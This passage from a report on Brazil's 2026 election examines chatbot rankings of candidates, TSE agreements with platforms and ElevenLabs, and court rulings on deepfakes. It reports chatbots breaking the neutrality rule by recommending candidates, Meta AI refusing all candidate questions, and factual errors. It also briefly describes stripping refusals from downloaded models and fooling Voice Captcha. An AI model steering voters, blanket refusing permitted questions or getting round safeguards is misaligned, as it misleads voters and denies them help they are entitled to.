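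Some of the May answers break the rule under any interpretation. Asked about crime, Grok made a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado, a presidential contender, for his record of reducing violence. Asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity instead answered who was likely to win. It called Tarcísio de Freitas "the strongest name", citing polls and an 82.5% chance of winning on a prediction market. According to ITS Rio's second *Boca de IA* report (2026), Perplexity drew on Polymarket, a foreign betting site, although Brazil had banned election contracts of this kind in April.

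Other answers are much less clear-cut. Claude declined to name a best candidate, then summarized the main candidates in the polls, beginning with Lula. The researchers counted this as ranking, but someone who wanted a neutral explanation of the race might call it a good answer.

### What the comparison shows about the rule

Meta AI accounts for the entire rise from March to May. The average for the other six systems fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The rise therefore does not show that the rule had no effect, much less that it made chatbots worse.

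In early April, Meta replaced the Llama model behind its chatbot with a new one called Muse. The old version had systematically blocked political questions. The new one answered them with lists and tables of candidates, sometimes adding a section on what people were saying on Instagram and Facebook. ITS Rio pointed to the new model as a possible cause of the change. Meta's chatbot thus began answering such questions after the TSE had banned the company from ranking candidates in March, though the reasons probably had nothing to do with Brazil.

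The samples are also very small. With 11 answers per system, a single answer moves the score by nine points, and ChatGPT's score rose by only that much. DeepSeek's fall from 73% to 36% is a difference of four answers. On Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if DeepSeek's behaviour had not changed. Claude's rise in May is also a difference of about four answers. Only the change in Meta AI is too large to attribute to chance.

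Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, and the researchers analysed only one answer per question in each round. DeepSeek's July score suggests its improvement in May was either chance or temporary. A change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rebound, because in July DeepSeek ranked candidates in every answer about the presidential race and in 81% of answers about races for governor.

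The mix of questions explains part of the rise in the overall average between May and July. The chatbots ranked candidates for governor more often (93%) than presidential candidates (81%), and the July round had far more questions about governors. With the same mix of questions as in May, the July average would have been about 86% instead of 90%.

Nobody was officially a candidate during any of these rounds, since parties choose their candidates at conventions from late July. Items I and II refer to candidates, campaigns and parties, so a company could argue that they did not yet protect people who only hoped to run. That argument might succeed in court, though it would be a weak excuse for telling a voter which party's likely candidate to prefer.

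To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need to ask each question many times and run the same test on a country without such a ban, such as Colombia, which also elected a president in 2026. If chatbots had stopped ranking Brazilian candidates but continued to rank Colombian ones, the rule would be the obvious explanation. ITS Rio has since started a public archive that would be useful for a better study. According to its *Boca de IA* website, the institute collects chatbot answers about the races for president and governor every day. However, it collects them through the companies' developer interfaces, and these answers can differ from what voters see in the apps.

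The study is much better evidence of how the systems behaved at particular times. All seven still gave some answers that ranked candidates both two and four months after the rule took effect. The study does not cover the July ordinance or the compliance plans, which came later.

### Prosecutors and later tests

Federal prosecutors added the May report to the file of a procedure that, judging by its number, dates from 2025. ITS Rio conducted the July round in partnership with the federal prosecution service, according to *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026). Terra published the July results on 6 August, ten days before the deadline for compliance plans. Nunes Marques therefore had outside evidence for checking the companies' promises about their chatbots.

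Some of the July answers complied with the rules. DeepSeek named nobody when asked for the best candidate for governor of Pernambuco, and suggested comparing proposals, administrative experience and alliances. ChatGPT gave criteria instead of names when asked whom to vote for as president, the first time it had done so since the study began. Grok avoided an explicit recommendation on the race in Ceará but opened with Ciro Gomes as the "strongest" candidate in the polls.

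Two more studies came out during the campaign. On 23 September, Panho (2026), in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*, reported that an analysis of 1,679 conversations and 18,360 answers from six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, found that such tools suggested candidates. On 2 October, Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reported that a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute, found that AI systems avoided recommendations but named Lula first in 98.7% of answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro.

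Caparroz notes that the order of names in the FGV result is not a sign of political preference. It isn't alphabetical either, since Flávio comes before Lula and Bolsonaro before both Lula and Silva. The systems may put the sitting president first, or follow the polls, which Lula led for much of the year. Under a strict reading of "prioritise", such an answer could still break the rule. The two headlines therefore don't show whether chatbots improved in late September or the researchers counted different things.

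### The case for the ban

Experiments published in December 2025 give the best reason to worry about chatbots and voting. Researchers had chatbots argue for a candidate and measured people's preferences before and after the conversation. ensegundos.do's *Cuidado con el chatbot* (2025) reports that some supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, shifts reached ten points, and about one participant in ten changed their voting intention. The chatbots were most persuasive when they were polite and gave evidence.

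These results justify a ban on chatbots that campaign. They support a ban on lists less strongly, because a voter who reads a list of names in poll order has not talked with a system built to persuade her. The Brazilian studies did not measure whether the answers changed any votes.

Boselli and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answer is private and personalised, so nobody else can check it. This concern applies however persuasive chatbots are. A candidate can reply to a rival's television advertisement, but she has no way of knowing that a chatbot has misdescribed her record to thousands of people. The note cites a survey by the research group Aláfia Lab, which found that 9.7% of Brazilians used AI chatbots as a source of information, including 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34. Those shares were modest, but a few companies supplied most of the answers, and a small bias in one popular model could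 reach more people than any newspaper's endorsement. Cármen Lúcia had warned in January that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the vote, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

Errors are another reason for caution. In March, Perplexity stated in one answer that Brazil would have no presidential election in 2026, and DeepSeek listed a social organisation as a presidential contender. In Ekō's test, Meta AI denied that Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted and imprisoned over the attempted coup. ITS Rio found factual errors in only 4% of answers in both March and May, but a voter cannot know which answers contain them. Items I and II stop a chatbot from recommending a candidate on the basis of a false claim, but not from making the claim.

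### The objections and some replies

The ban deprives voters of useful help. Many people know little about the candidates for federal deputy and the state legislature, and a chatbot could save them hours by narrowing hundreds of names down to a handful with views similar to their own. The ban applies even when an adult asks for this help.

One objection to using chatbots for voting advice is that they are least reliable where voters most need them. In the July round, answers about governors contained more factual errors than answers about the presidency, and error rates were highest for states in the North and Northeast. Errors are probably more common for state deputies than for governors, because less information about them is available online. The poll-based answers also gave lesser-known politicians little attention. In May, few of the systems mentioned low-polling contenders such as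 Samara Martins or Hertz Dias. A full list of candidates with links to their manifestos would be fairer, though it would take longer to read.

This reply is convincing for the technology of mid-2026. It would be less convincing for a chatbot that could read every manifesto accurately and show its sources, but the ban makes no exception for such a chatbot.

More immediately, the wording is so vague that any order of names might count as ranking, which makes it safest for a company to refuse all questions about candidates. Meta AI did this in March and got the best score in the study, 0%, so a regulator that relied on this score would reward the least helpful system. Meta AI directed nobody to the TSE, a regional court or a party, and when asked who the presidential contenders were, it replied that it could not find specific information.

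The TSE could reduce the problem without changing the resolution by explaining how it interprets the four verbs. It could allow complete lists in alphabetical or random order, and poll results when the user asks for polls, while still forbidding a chatbot from naming whoever is leading when asked who is "best". Companies would then have a standard they could build to and test against. ITS Rio was right to state its own definition openly, but for now its percentages measure compliance with that definition and not necessarily with the law.

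Neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a candidate falsely claims that the voting machines change votes, and a user asks whether this is true. The correct answer disfavours the candidate, and item II forbids disfavouring "directly or indirectly". Read literally, the rule would push a chatbot towards treating both sides as equally credible. That would be a perverse result for a court that runs the machines and requires platforms to remove false claims about them. The sensible reading applies item II to opinions and preferences, but not to well-sourced facts. The risk is real. In September, *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral* (Mori, 2026) reported on a study by the research centre InternetLab, which found that generative AI tools had been reinforcing distrust in the electoral system.

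Enforcement is hard because the companies are mostly foreign and their chatbots' answers vary from one conversation to the next, so a screenshot of one bad answer proves little about the system. Nascimento (2026) argued in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that the rule already existed and that Brazil now needed public tests of whether chatbots complied with it. This seems right, because a fixed set of questions, repeated many times on every major system and scored under a published definition, would give the TSE firmer evidence than the companies' own descriptions of their safeguards. Some of the questions would have to stay secret until after the vote, since the companies might train their systems to pass the known ones.

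Even good tests would not cover open-weight models, such as those DeepSeek publishes, which anyone can download and run. Like the ban on sexual images, the rule applies to DeepSeek's own chatbot but not to a person who runs the same model at home. Anyone with some technical skill can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals. It is unclear whether a company that publishes model files but runs no service "offers" an AI system under Article 28.

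This gap is tolerable for private use, because most people use the large apps and someone who sets up a model at home to ask for voting advice has deliberately sought it. The greater danger is a small website or messaging bot that runs a modified model, presents itself as neutral and steers thousands of voters towards one candidate. Like the small apps built on OpenAI's models, such a bot would probably fall outside the compliance plans, and the TSE might not find it until after the first round.

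## Voluntary agreements with platforms and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs

The TSE also sought voluntary cooperation from technology companies. On 16 July 2026, Nunes Marques held a ceremony in Brasília for memoranda of understanding with seven platform companies: Google, Meta, X, TikTok, Telegram, LinkedIn and the short-video app Kwai. Three AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs, signed terms of adhesion to the court's permanent programme against disinformation. They were the first AI companies to join it, according to TeleSíntese's *TSE inclui OpenAI, Anthropic e ElevenLabs em programa de combate à desinformação* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *TSE firma cooperação com big techs e empresas de IA* (2026) noted that the ceremony lasted about 15 minutes and that only Nunes Marques spoke.

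DeepSeek and Perplexity, whose chatbots ITS Rio had been testing, did not sign on 16 July. X's Brazilian subsidiary signed, but SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, did not. The list of signatories does not show whether the court invited the absent companies.

### What the platforms and the court promised

The court set up the programme in 2021 to counter disinformation about the electoral courts, the voting machines and the electoral process, and the memoranda have the same focus. That focus clearly includes a fake announcement that polling stations will close early, but a cloned voice of a candidate insulting pensioners is a borderline case at best. Among the six memoranda with companies other than Meta, AI appears only in those with Google and X. Both companies agreed to exchange information and good practice with the court on the deceptive use of digital technology, "especially" AI systems,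 but neither memorandum commits the company to a particular safeguard.

Most of the promises concern official information and training. In its memorandum with the TSE, TikTok agreed to build an election information centre and attach an "election label" linking to it on related videos. The label identifies a video's subject but does not indicate whether AI made it. X promised its best efforts to show notices that direct users to the court's website. Google's memorandum with the TSE includes Project Shield, its service for protecting websites from attacks, and a public page on search trends. Google lists the trends page among its measures to contain disinformation, although the page does not remove or correct any content.

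*Eleições 2026* (Gusmão, 2026) called Meta's partnership the broadest. Meta agreed to show users official messages, to let the court contact voters through WhatsApp's business tools, and to provide a library of political advertisements. It also agreed to take reports of mass messaging on WhatsApp. This last commitment is one of the more useful, because the advertising rules exempt consensual private messages and mass mailings can be hard for outsiders to detect.

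Under its memorandum with the TSE, Telegram gives the court technical advice and access to its programming interface, and the court has to build and pay for its official bot. Gusmão, however, reported that Telegram would create the bot.

The court's other duties are to arrange training dates with the regional courts, name contact people, attend regular meetings and publish the memoranda. The agreements involve no payments between the parties.

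### When the court reports a post

In practice, the memoranda mainly create a channel for the court to report posts without a judicial order. Several companies use SIADE, the court's alert system for election disinformation. The companies apply different rules to the reports.

| Company | Channel | Rules that apply to the reports | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Dedicated e-mail address | X's own rules only | 24 hours to receive and process |
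| Google | SIADE | Google's policies | None |
| LinkedIn | SIADE, after screening by the court | LinkedIn's policies | None |
| TikTok | A channel that TikTok names | TikTok's policies and the law | None |
| Telegram | SIADE | The court's resolution on electoral advertising | None |
| Kwai | SIADE | The same resolution, with the 2026 changes | None |

The third column matters most for deepfakes. Telegram and Kwai accept reports of possible breaches of the resolution, which contains the AI rules. X considers only its own policies. If it received a report about a labelled deepfake that the March rules forbid but its own policies allow, it could leave the video online without breaching the memorandum.

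X's deadline only requires it to "process" a report within 24 hours, which does not mean removing the post. If the court reported a fake at noon on Saturday 3 October, X could meet the deadline by finishing its review at noon on Sunday, while people were voting.

Under the memorandum that the TSE (2026) signed with X, a report does not oblige X to preserve data about the account beyond the ordinary legal period. To have the data kept longer, the authorities must make a separate legal request. The TSE's *Termo de Cooperação* with Verifact, a company that captures online content as evidence, also covers the 2026 election and gave the court another way to secure some of the evidence. However, a captured page preserves what the public saw and seldom reveals who was behind an anonymous account.

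Cláudio Albuquerque, who sits on the disinformation committee of the regional electoral court in Amazonas, told Gusmão that the agreements were neither censorship nor a transfer of decisions to the platforms. He is right about court orders, which all six memoranda keep separate from the reporting channel. But X, Google and LinkedIn decide how to handle the reports under their own policies.

The opposite worry is that a company might delete a lawful post to stay on good terms with the court, since a report from a court that can also issue orders carries more weight than one from an ordinary user. None of the six memoranda requires anyone to tell the post's author that the report came from the court. LinkedIn's has the best safeguard because the TSE must first screen each complaint against its public repository of past decisions. That ties a report to something judges have already ruled on,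 though it helps less with a new kind of fake.

Candidates and voters cannot use these channels directly. They depend on the platforms' public channels, and the civil-society survey reported by Conectas found problems with those too.

### What follows from a breach

The memoranda themselves set no penalties for a company that breaks its commitments. X's text rules out liability and sanctions if the company fails to meet an obligation, and Telegram's rules out both as well as fines. The other four contain no such clause. Either side can leave any of the six agreements at any time by written notice. Much of the wording is also noncommittal. Telegram "declares the intention" to act, and Kwai makes several promises subject to its operational capacity.

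A platform that ignores a report could still be jointly liable under the binding rules for leaving an illegal deepfake online, and after an alert from the court it would struggle to argue that it had not known. The memoranda do not release companies from any legal duty. They may therefore have had more force than their terms suggest, at least for content that the resolution already forbids.

The 2022 election gives some reason to doubt such agreements. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil investigations show that big tech companies are breaking electoral court memorandum* describes two investigations published less than two months before the vote. In one, NetLab, a laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that Meta had approved at least 21 Facebook advertisements containing electoral disinformation between 26 June and 31 July. In the other, researchers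 including a team from the Federal University of Bahia found flaws in how Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube checked content, although all three were covered by memoranda.

The count of 21 advertisements is a minimum, and it does not establish an error rate or show how Meta would have behaved without an agreement. But advertisements are the easiest content for a platform to control, because it can review each one before publication. Rafael Hoff, a communication researcher at the Federal University of Amazonas, told Gusmão that penalties should be proportional to the harm done or to the companies' profits from disinformation, but the 2026 memoranda contain no penalties.

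### The list of prohibited voices

The agreement with ElevenLabs is more specific. The company sells software that generates speech and can clone a voice from a recording. In August, TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) announced a list of "prohibited voices" of candidates and electoral authorities. Terra's *Eleições 2026* (2026) had explained on 30 July how the list would work.

The court chooses the voices to protect, and ElevenLabs adds them to its No-Go Voices database. When a user uploads a recording to clone, the system compares it with the protected voices and refuses to create the clone if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. The match does not have to be exact, so the system should also block a slightly altered recording.

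João Paulo Rio Branco, who heads the company's public-sector partnerships, told Terra that the court could add "other" presidential candidates, candidates for governor, Supreme Court judges or any political figure it considered at risk. The word "other" implies that some presidential candidates were already on the list.

ElevenLabs has a second check, Voice Captcha, for all users who want to clone a voice. The user must read a randomly generated text aloud, and the system compares this recording with the uploaded sample and allows the clone only if both come from the same person. Someone who uploaded an old interview with a governor would fail, because the governor would have to read the text.

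The list is useful mainly when somebody gets round Voice Captcha. A forger could clone the governor's voice with another program, have the clone read the random text and play the result to ElevenLabs. Voice Captcha might accept the two recordings because they would match each other. The list could still stop the forger, because both recordings would also match the governor's voice.

This agreement fills a gap in the March rules, which do not expressly require AI companies to refuse to clone a candidate's voice. The Rio Times reported that legal experts criticized the rules for placing the burden of enforcement on social networks and too little of it on AI developers. With the list, the developer can act before there is any content to remove.

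### Consent, parody and mistaken matches

A similarity check can recognise a voice but cannot detect why it is being cloned. Suppose a listed candidate wants to clone her own voice so that she can record messages while she is ill. She should pass Voice Captcha, since she can read the text herself, but the similarity check would match her voice to the one on the list and block her. ElevenLabs would have to make an exception, and the court would then have to decide whether it wanted one, given that the deepfake ban, as written in March, applied even to people who had consented.

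Parody raises the same difficulty. The system has to decide whether to block a voice clone before it has said anything, so it can't distinguish a comedian who wants to parody the president from a forger. It might also stop a very good impressionist from cloning his own imitation. Comedians can still do impressions in person, so the list takes away only one of their tools. This restriction seems reasonable during a campaign, but a permanent ban on cloning politicians for satire would be harder to defend.

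The other drawback is mistaken matches, which become more common as the list grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that the court lists 200 voices, 10,000 people a day upload samples, and the system wrongly matches one pair of voices in a million. The system would make two million comparisons a day and turn away about two innocent users. With 20,000 protected voices, the same error rate would produce about 200 mistakes a day. ElevenLabs could reduce these mistakes by raising the matching threshold, but more disguised clones would then get through.

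Starting with the best-known politicians is sensible because they are the most likely targets. But this approach leaves candidates for state deputy with less protection, and a fake of one of their voices might go unchallenged for longer because few reporters know the real one.

### What one company's list cannot reach

A user whom ElevenLabs refuses can try another voice service, since no other company has to consult the list, or run a freely downloadable model. The agreement therefore mostly deters people who want a quick fake from a familiar website and will not look for another tool. This is useful because many political fakes are probably casual work, but the agreement would delay an organised campaign with a technician by an afternoon at most.

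The block also takes effect when somebody tries to create a clone, so it would not by itself deal with a clone made before the court listed the voice. It would not stop an invented news presenter from reading out false polling hours either, because that voice belongs to nobody on the list.

The court could have sought a list of protected voices shared by all voice companies, which would reach further than an agreement with ElevenLabs alone. But a shared list would also give voice profiles of politicians and judges to many more companies, some with poor security. A central service that returns only "protected" or "not protected" would reduce that risk, though people running models on their own computers could still bypass it.

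For fakes that slip through, the partnership includes help with verifying suspicious audio. Independent research suggests this is difficult. In *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) built a collection of fake Brazilian political speech and found that current detectors performed poorly on this unfamiliar material. The model used to produce the fake and the extent of the manipulation affected the results more than the speaker's demographic group did. A detector that works well on one company's voices may therefore fail on another's, and the court cannot know in advance which program a forger will use. The finding does not count against the list, which is meant to identify whose voice is in a recording, not whether the recording is fake.

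ElevenLabs had its own interests in the partnership. It describes its memorandum with the TSE as its first with a national electoral authority. Its technology also provides the voice for the court's Electoral Assistant, which answers voters' questions on the website, in the app and on WhatsApp. Spoken answers help people who have difficulty reading. ElevenLabs is therefore both a supplier to the court and its partner in policing voice fakes, which is a good reason for someone else to test the list.

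Such a test would need the numbers of protected voices and blocked attempts, and the share of blocks that were mistakes. Terra's account describes the design before the campaign began, so it is not evidence of how the list performed. With the court's permission, an outside researcher could learn a good deal by trying to clone a few listed voices on ElevenLabs and its competitors.

### The guide and the advisory council

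On 3 August, Nunes Marques signed an agreement with the Attorney General's Office (AGU), which represents the federal government in court, on good practice in the use of AI. The TSE (2026) announced it the same day. O Dia's *Tribunal Eleitoral e AGU vão lançar guia para uso de IA* (2026) reported that the agreement would lead to a guide for public bodies, parties, candidates and platforms.

Campaigns needed a guide because the labelling duty and the deepfake ban were hard to reconcile, and a few worked examples could have saved them a lot of legal fees. The official campaign was due to start 13 days later, which left little time to write it. A guide also cannot bind judges, so a candidate who followed it could still lose in court. The AGU was a slightly awkward partner because the president appoints its head, and Lula, the sitting president, was running for re-election. This matters less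 because the guide cannot create rules.

The court added an advisory council on information integrity on 4 August, through Ordinance 495/2026. The council could only advise on matters involving the companies, because the court's president still decided on their compliance plans.

### How the agreements compare with binding duties

The memoranda took effect on 23 July, when Nunes Marques signed them, 24 days before the compliance plans were due. For a single urgent fake, however, a binding court order was faster. Neisser estimated that a removal order from the electoral courts would take one or two hours, compared with X's 24 hours for a report. Reports are better suited to doubtful posts, because a judge might hesitate to issue an order, while a platform could add context or limit the post's reach.

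The agreements bind only the companies that signed them, while the March rules also apply to other providers within their scope, including DeepSeek and Perplexity. However, the agreements can cover measures that the court had no clear power to require, such as the voice list. The court secured that protection without waiting for Congress or defending a new duty in litigation, but only from one company.

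The memoranda differ most from the compliance plans in accountability. Companies that file compliance plans must report their results in December, but none of the six memoranda requires a count of the court's reports or of what the companies did with them. LinkedIn comes closest, with a promise to publish its half-yearly transparency report in Portuguese. Kwai's memorandum with the TSE bars either side from releasing information from their joint work without the other's agreement.

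## Two rulings on what counts as a deepfake

Article 9-C bans deepfakes meant to help or harm a candidacy, and its wording covers even those that fool nobody. In May 2026, all seven judges of the TSE applied the ban to a humorous video of foreign celebrities. On 1 September, a divided court held that it covers only electoral advertising that could pass for a real recording. Six of the seven judges took part in both decisions.

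### Celebrity endorsements in Fortaleza

In 2024 Evandro Leitão was running for mayor of Fortaleza, the capital of the north-eastern state of Ceará. He posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to support him. AI had altered their speech to make them say "Closed with Leitão", a literal translation of a Brazilian expression for being on somebody's side. The other party to the case over the video was André Fernandes, his rival for mayor.

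An electoral judge fined Leitão R$15,000, but the regional electoral court of Ceará cancelled the fine. The regional court thought such a video could not favour or harm a candidacy, or even create "mental states" in voters, an old term in Brazilian electoral law for influencing people's emotions by artificial means. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the TSE, deciding alone, restored the fine. Leitão appealed to the full TSE, which unanimously rejected his appeal in an online session that ended on 8 May, according to the judgment, TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026).

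Leitão's lawyers had a respectable case. They described the video as plainly humorous and crudely edited, and argued that the ban was aimed at manipulation that voters cannot detect. They cited regional courts that required a deepfake to look plausible, and ADI 4451, in which the Supreme Federal Court (STF) protected satire about candidates. They also relied on the structure of Article 9-C. Its opening sentence concerns notoriously false or decontextualised facts that could harm the contest, so they read the deepfake paragraph below it as covering only such content. Brazilian drafting practice gives this argument some support, because a paragraph normally completes the article's opening sentence or makes an exception to it.

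Cueva replied that the ban has an "objective nature", meaning that manipulating someone's image or voice for an electoral purpose is enough to break it. The complainant does not have to prove that the video could mislead voters. Cueva's vote emphasises the text of the paragraph, including the words "even with authorization", but does not discuss satire or the STF precedent.

Two of his colleagues had decided similar cases on their own in 2025. André Mendonça upheld a fine over an AI video in which Donald Trump seemed to support a candidate in the state of São Paulo. Floriano de Azevedo Marques upheld a ruling from Pernambuco against a manipulated Instagram video.

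Cueva based the fine on the disputed Article 57-D of the Elections Law. He cited a precedent that extends the article beyond anonymous posts to abuses of free expression in online electoral advertising, such as insults, defamation and claims the author knows to be false. An invented endorsement by Tom Cruise fits the last category, even if few voters would have believed it. Cueva refused to reduce the fine because it was within the legal range.

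The strict reading is easy to apply because a judge does not have to guess how many people would take a joke seriously, but it does not distinguish a crude joke from a forged confession.

### The simulated Jair Bolsonaro

The Liberal Party nominated Flávio Bolsonaro for president at its national convention in São Paulo on 25 July 2026. His father, who had received a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt (AP, 2026), was under house arrest on humanitarian grounds, so the party showed an AI simulation of him. According to Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026), the simulation began with a notice that it was an AI simulation of his image and voice and not him.

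According to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), the script described the former president as "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and had him ask supporters to receive his son "with open arms". Correio Braziliense quoted another line, "Brazil has a future and the future is Flávio Bolsonaro president".

The Brazil of Hope Federation, an alliance of Lula's Workers' Party with the Communist Party of Brazil and the Green Party, complained to the TSE. It argued that the video broke the deepfake ban and was electoral advertising before the legal start of the campaign on 16 August. It wanted the court to remove the video and punish the candidate.

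Flávio Bolsonaro's lawyers called the simulation a "technological puppet" and compared it to the paper puppets and masks that Brazilian campaigns have always used (Mac Cord and Souza, 2026). They argued that nobody was misled, because a watermark and announcements had told the audience that it was AI, and that the words "with open arms" were far from an explicit request for votes. The puppet comparison is weak, because someone in a Bolsonaro mask does not speak in Bolsonaro's voice. The notice at the start of the video is a better defence.

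Before the official campaign, Brazilian law lets politicians present themselves as future candidates and seek political support as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes. But the TSE's resolution on electoral advertising lets judges infer such a request from other words with the same meaning. The phrase "The future is Flávio Bolsonaro president" comes fairly close to such a request.

### Whether Jair Bolsonaro consented

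Alexandre de Moraes, the STF judge supervising Bolsonaro's sentence, had already forbidden him to use social media, even through other people. Moraes gave the defence 48 hours to explain whether Bolsonaro had authorised the video. If he had, Moraes wrote, Bolsonaro could be moved from house arrest to prison. If he had not, the party and Flávio Bolsonaro had disobeyed a court order and might have made a deepfake.

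The former president's lawyers answered that he had not authorised the video and could not have done so, because the courts had suspended his visits on 17 July and barred Flávio from seeing him for 90 days. José Jance Marques, a lawyer and AI researcher at the University of Brasília, told Correio Braziliense that the video could not have been made without Bolsonaro, because cloning platforms require the person to read phrases and codes live. Careful platforms do require this, but anyone with old speeches and a freely downloadable model can make a clone without using those platforms. The lawyers had an obvious reason to deny that Bolsonaro had consented.

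Moraes described a deepfake as something made without the person's express authorisation, but Article 9-C of the electoral rules applies even when the person has agreed, as reported in Jornal de Brasília's *Kassio reunirá ministros e pautará julgamento* (2026). Three TSE judges thought the video was a matter for the electoral court, not the STF, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026).

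### Five weeks of disagreement

Before the convention, many lawyers took the ban literally. An interview in Correio Braziliense (2026) on 9 July described it as absolute, citing the risk that people would simulate fraud in the voting system or forge statements by the authorities. After the convention, people began to talk about a "good deepfake", one that simulates a real person without attacking opponents or spreading falsehoods. Maffi (2026), in *TSE cria regras para uso de IA nas eleições*, reported that the TSE's judges disagreed about whether such a video was lawful if it was not intended to deceive. Admar Gonzaga, a former TSE judge, told Amorim (2026), in *Os argumentos de um ex-ministro do TSE que não vê ilegalidade*, that the convention video was not meant to influence voters.

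Nunes Marques, the rapporteur, had already said in the press that the use of AI could not be criminalised, an unwise remark from the judge who would present the case. Even so, on 11 August Correio do Brasil's *Ministros do TSE tendem a impor uma multa por uso de IA* (2026) reported that the judges were leaning towards a fine. Grecchi (2026), in *TSE avalia limites para uso de IA na campanha eleitoral*, reported that Nunes Marques had called a meeting for 13 August to see whether they could agree. On 14 August, Fuzeira (2026), in *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes*, reported that they were still divided on the reach of the ban and the penalties.

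Richter reported that the judges met behind closed doors on 18 August and made no official statement afterwards. Judges may reasonably want to avoid contradicting one another in urgent cases, but the parties learned nothing from the meeting about which videos they could show, and the official campaign had begun two days earlier.

A less prominent case from the same month gave a better indication of the court's direction. In June, Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy from the Workers' Party, had posted an AI video of a football match in which Lula's team beat Flávio Bolsonaro's. The caption linked Bolsonaro's side to militias and organised crime. The Liberal Party complained, and Mendonça ordered the video removed within 24 hours. The full court unanimously confirmed his order on 14 August in TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026).

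Mendonça wrote that satire and football metaphors are ordinary in political debate. He objected to realistic images of real politicians with no clear AI label, since people often watch short clips without context and pay little attention. He refused the party's request to automatically block copies on other platforms, which could have blocked legitimate criticism and journalism.

The order barred Farias only from reposting the video without a label, so he could repost it with one. Under the objective reading from May, a label should not have made the video permissible if it was a deepfake. Azevedo Marques agreed with the removal but wrote a separate opinion to insist on that reading. He considered leaving out the label and fabricating speech for an electoral purpose two independent breaches, and concluded that Farias had committed both.

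On 25 August, Mendonça proposed a definition of a deepfake while ordering the removal of another video, this one of Flávio Bolsonaro, whose campaign argued that the scenes were false and made with AI. Agência Brasil's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026) quotes the definition, which would cover synthetic audio or video realistic enough to be "objectively" capable of creating a false impression of authenticity. Mendonça wanted to separate deepfakes from other AI content, which campaigns could use if they followed the labelling rules.

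### The ruling of 1 September

The full court decided the convention case a week later, 38 days after the video's first showing and 33 days before the first round. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that more than 50 other cases could depend on the result, including cases about videos that simulated political support or presented invented opinion polls.

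By four votes to three, the judges decided not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. They also adopted a general test. As Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) and TVT News described it, the ban applies when three conditions are met:

- the content, made or manipulated with AI or equivalent technology, is realistic enough to simulate a real recording;
- its purpose is to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or expression of a person, whether living, dead or fictional;
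- someone uses it as electoral advertising.

The majority decided the case on the third condition. It did not regard the convention video as electoral advertising, so the video's realism did not affect the outcome. The realism condition was mainly guidance for the other cases. *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026) also mentions verisimilitude, a term from Mendonça's proposal.

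Meio News reported that the judges voted 5–2 to limit the ban to electoral advertising, with Cueva and Azevedo Marques in the minority. AP reported the same 5–2 split as the vote on the definition of a deepfake. The Brazilian account is more detailed and probably more reliable, but it leaves unclear how many judges supported the realism condition. Press accounts also differ on the main vote, which Meio News described as the rejection of an urgent request and TVT News as a decision against a fine. If Meio News is right, the federation's complaint might still have been awaiting a final judgment.

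A third part of the ruling, which passed by 4–3, concerns online broadcasts. An expression of support does not become early electoral advertising just because the party convention is streamed. Judges have to consider its content, language, audience and context.

### How the judges divided

Nunes Marques wrote the prevailing vote, and Mendonça, José Antonio Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined him. He regarded the convention as a closed event, although the party had streamed it on YouTube. *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026) reports that he distinguished political support addressed to party members from advertising addressed to voters. TVT News reported that he also found no explicit request for votes. In his view, showing an AI video at a convention did not in itself prove an intention to get around electoral law.

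His distinction has a basis in the text, since Article 9-C begins by referring to electoral advertising. Parties also need to be able to persuade their own members. But his description of the event as closed is much less convincing, because anyone with an internet connection could watch it. A convention that nominates a presidential candidate is partly a show for the public, and the party must have known that clips would circulate.

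The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Article 3-C of the resolution, which extends the deepfake rules to political content outside the official campaign. If the ban applies only to content that counts as electoral advertising, Article 3-C adds little. The results can also be uneven. The football video's caption, as the judgment quotes it, contained no direct request for votes either, yet Mendonça treated the post as early negative advertising. Farias had posted the video to his public Instagram account, which had about 727,000 followers, so the different outcome must be due to the audience or the attack on an opponent.

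Cueva opened the dissent, and Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha voted with him. According to TVT News, they held that the court must consider the AI manipulation itself, whether or not the video explicitly asked for votes. Azevedo Marques made the argument more fully in his opinion in the football case. He wrote that synthetic speech is false because the person never said the words, even if the message is supposed to benefit the candidate, and that voters should decide on the basis of real statements.

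This argument explains why a notice might not be enough. The simulated Bolsonaro identified himself as AI, but the video still attributed a new endorsement to a man who, according to his lawyers, had not approved it. A viewer could know the images were artificial and still believe the message was his. The argument is weaker for a cartoon, where viewers know that the artist wrote the words.

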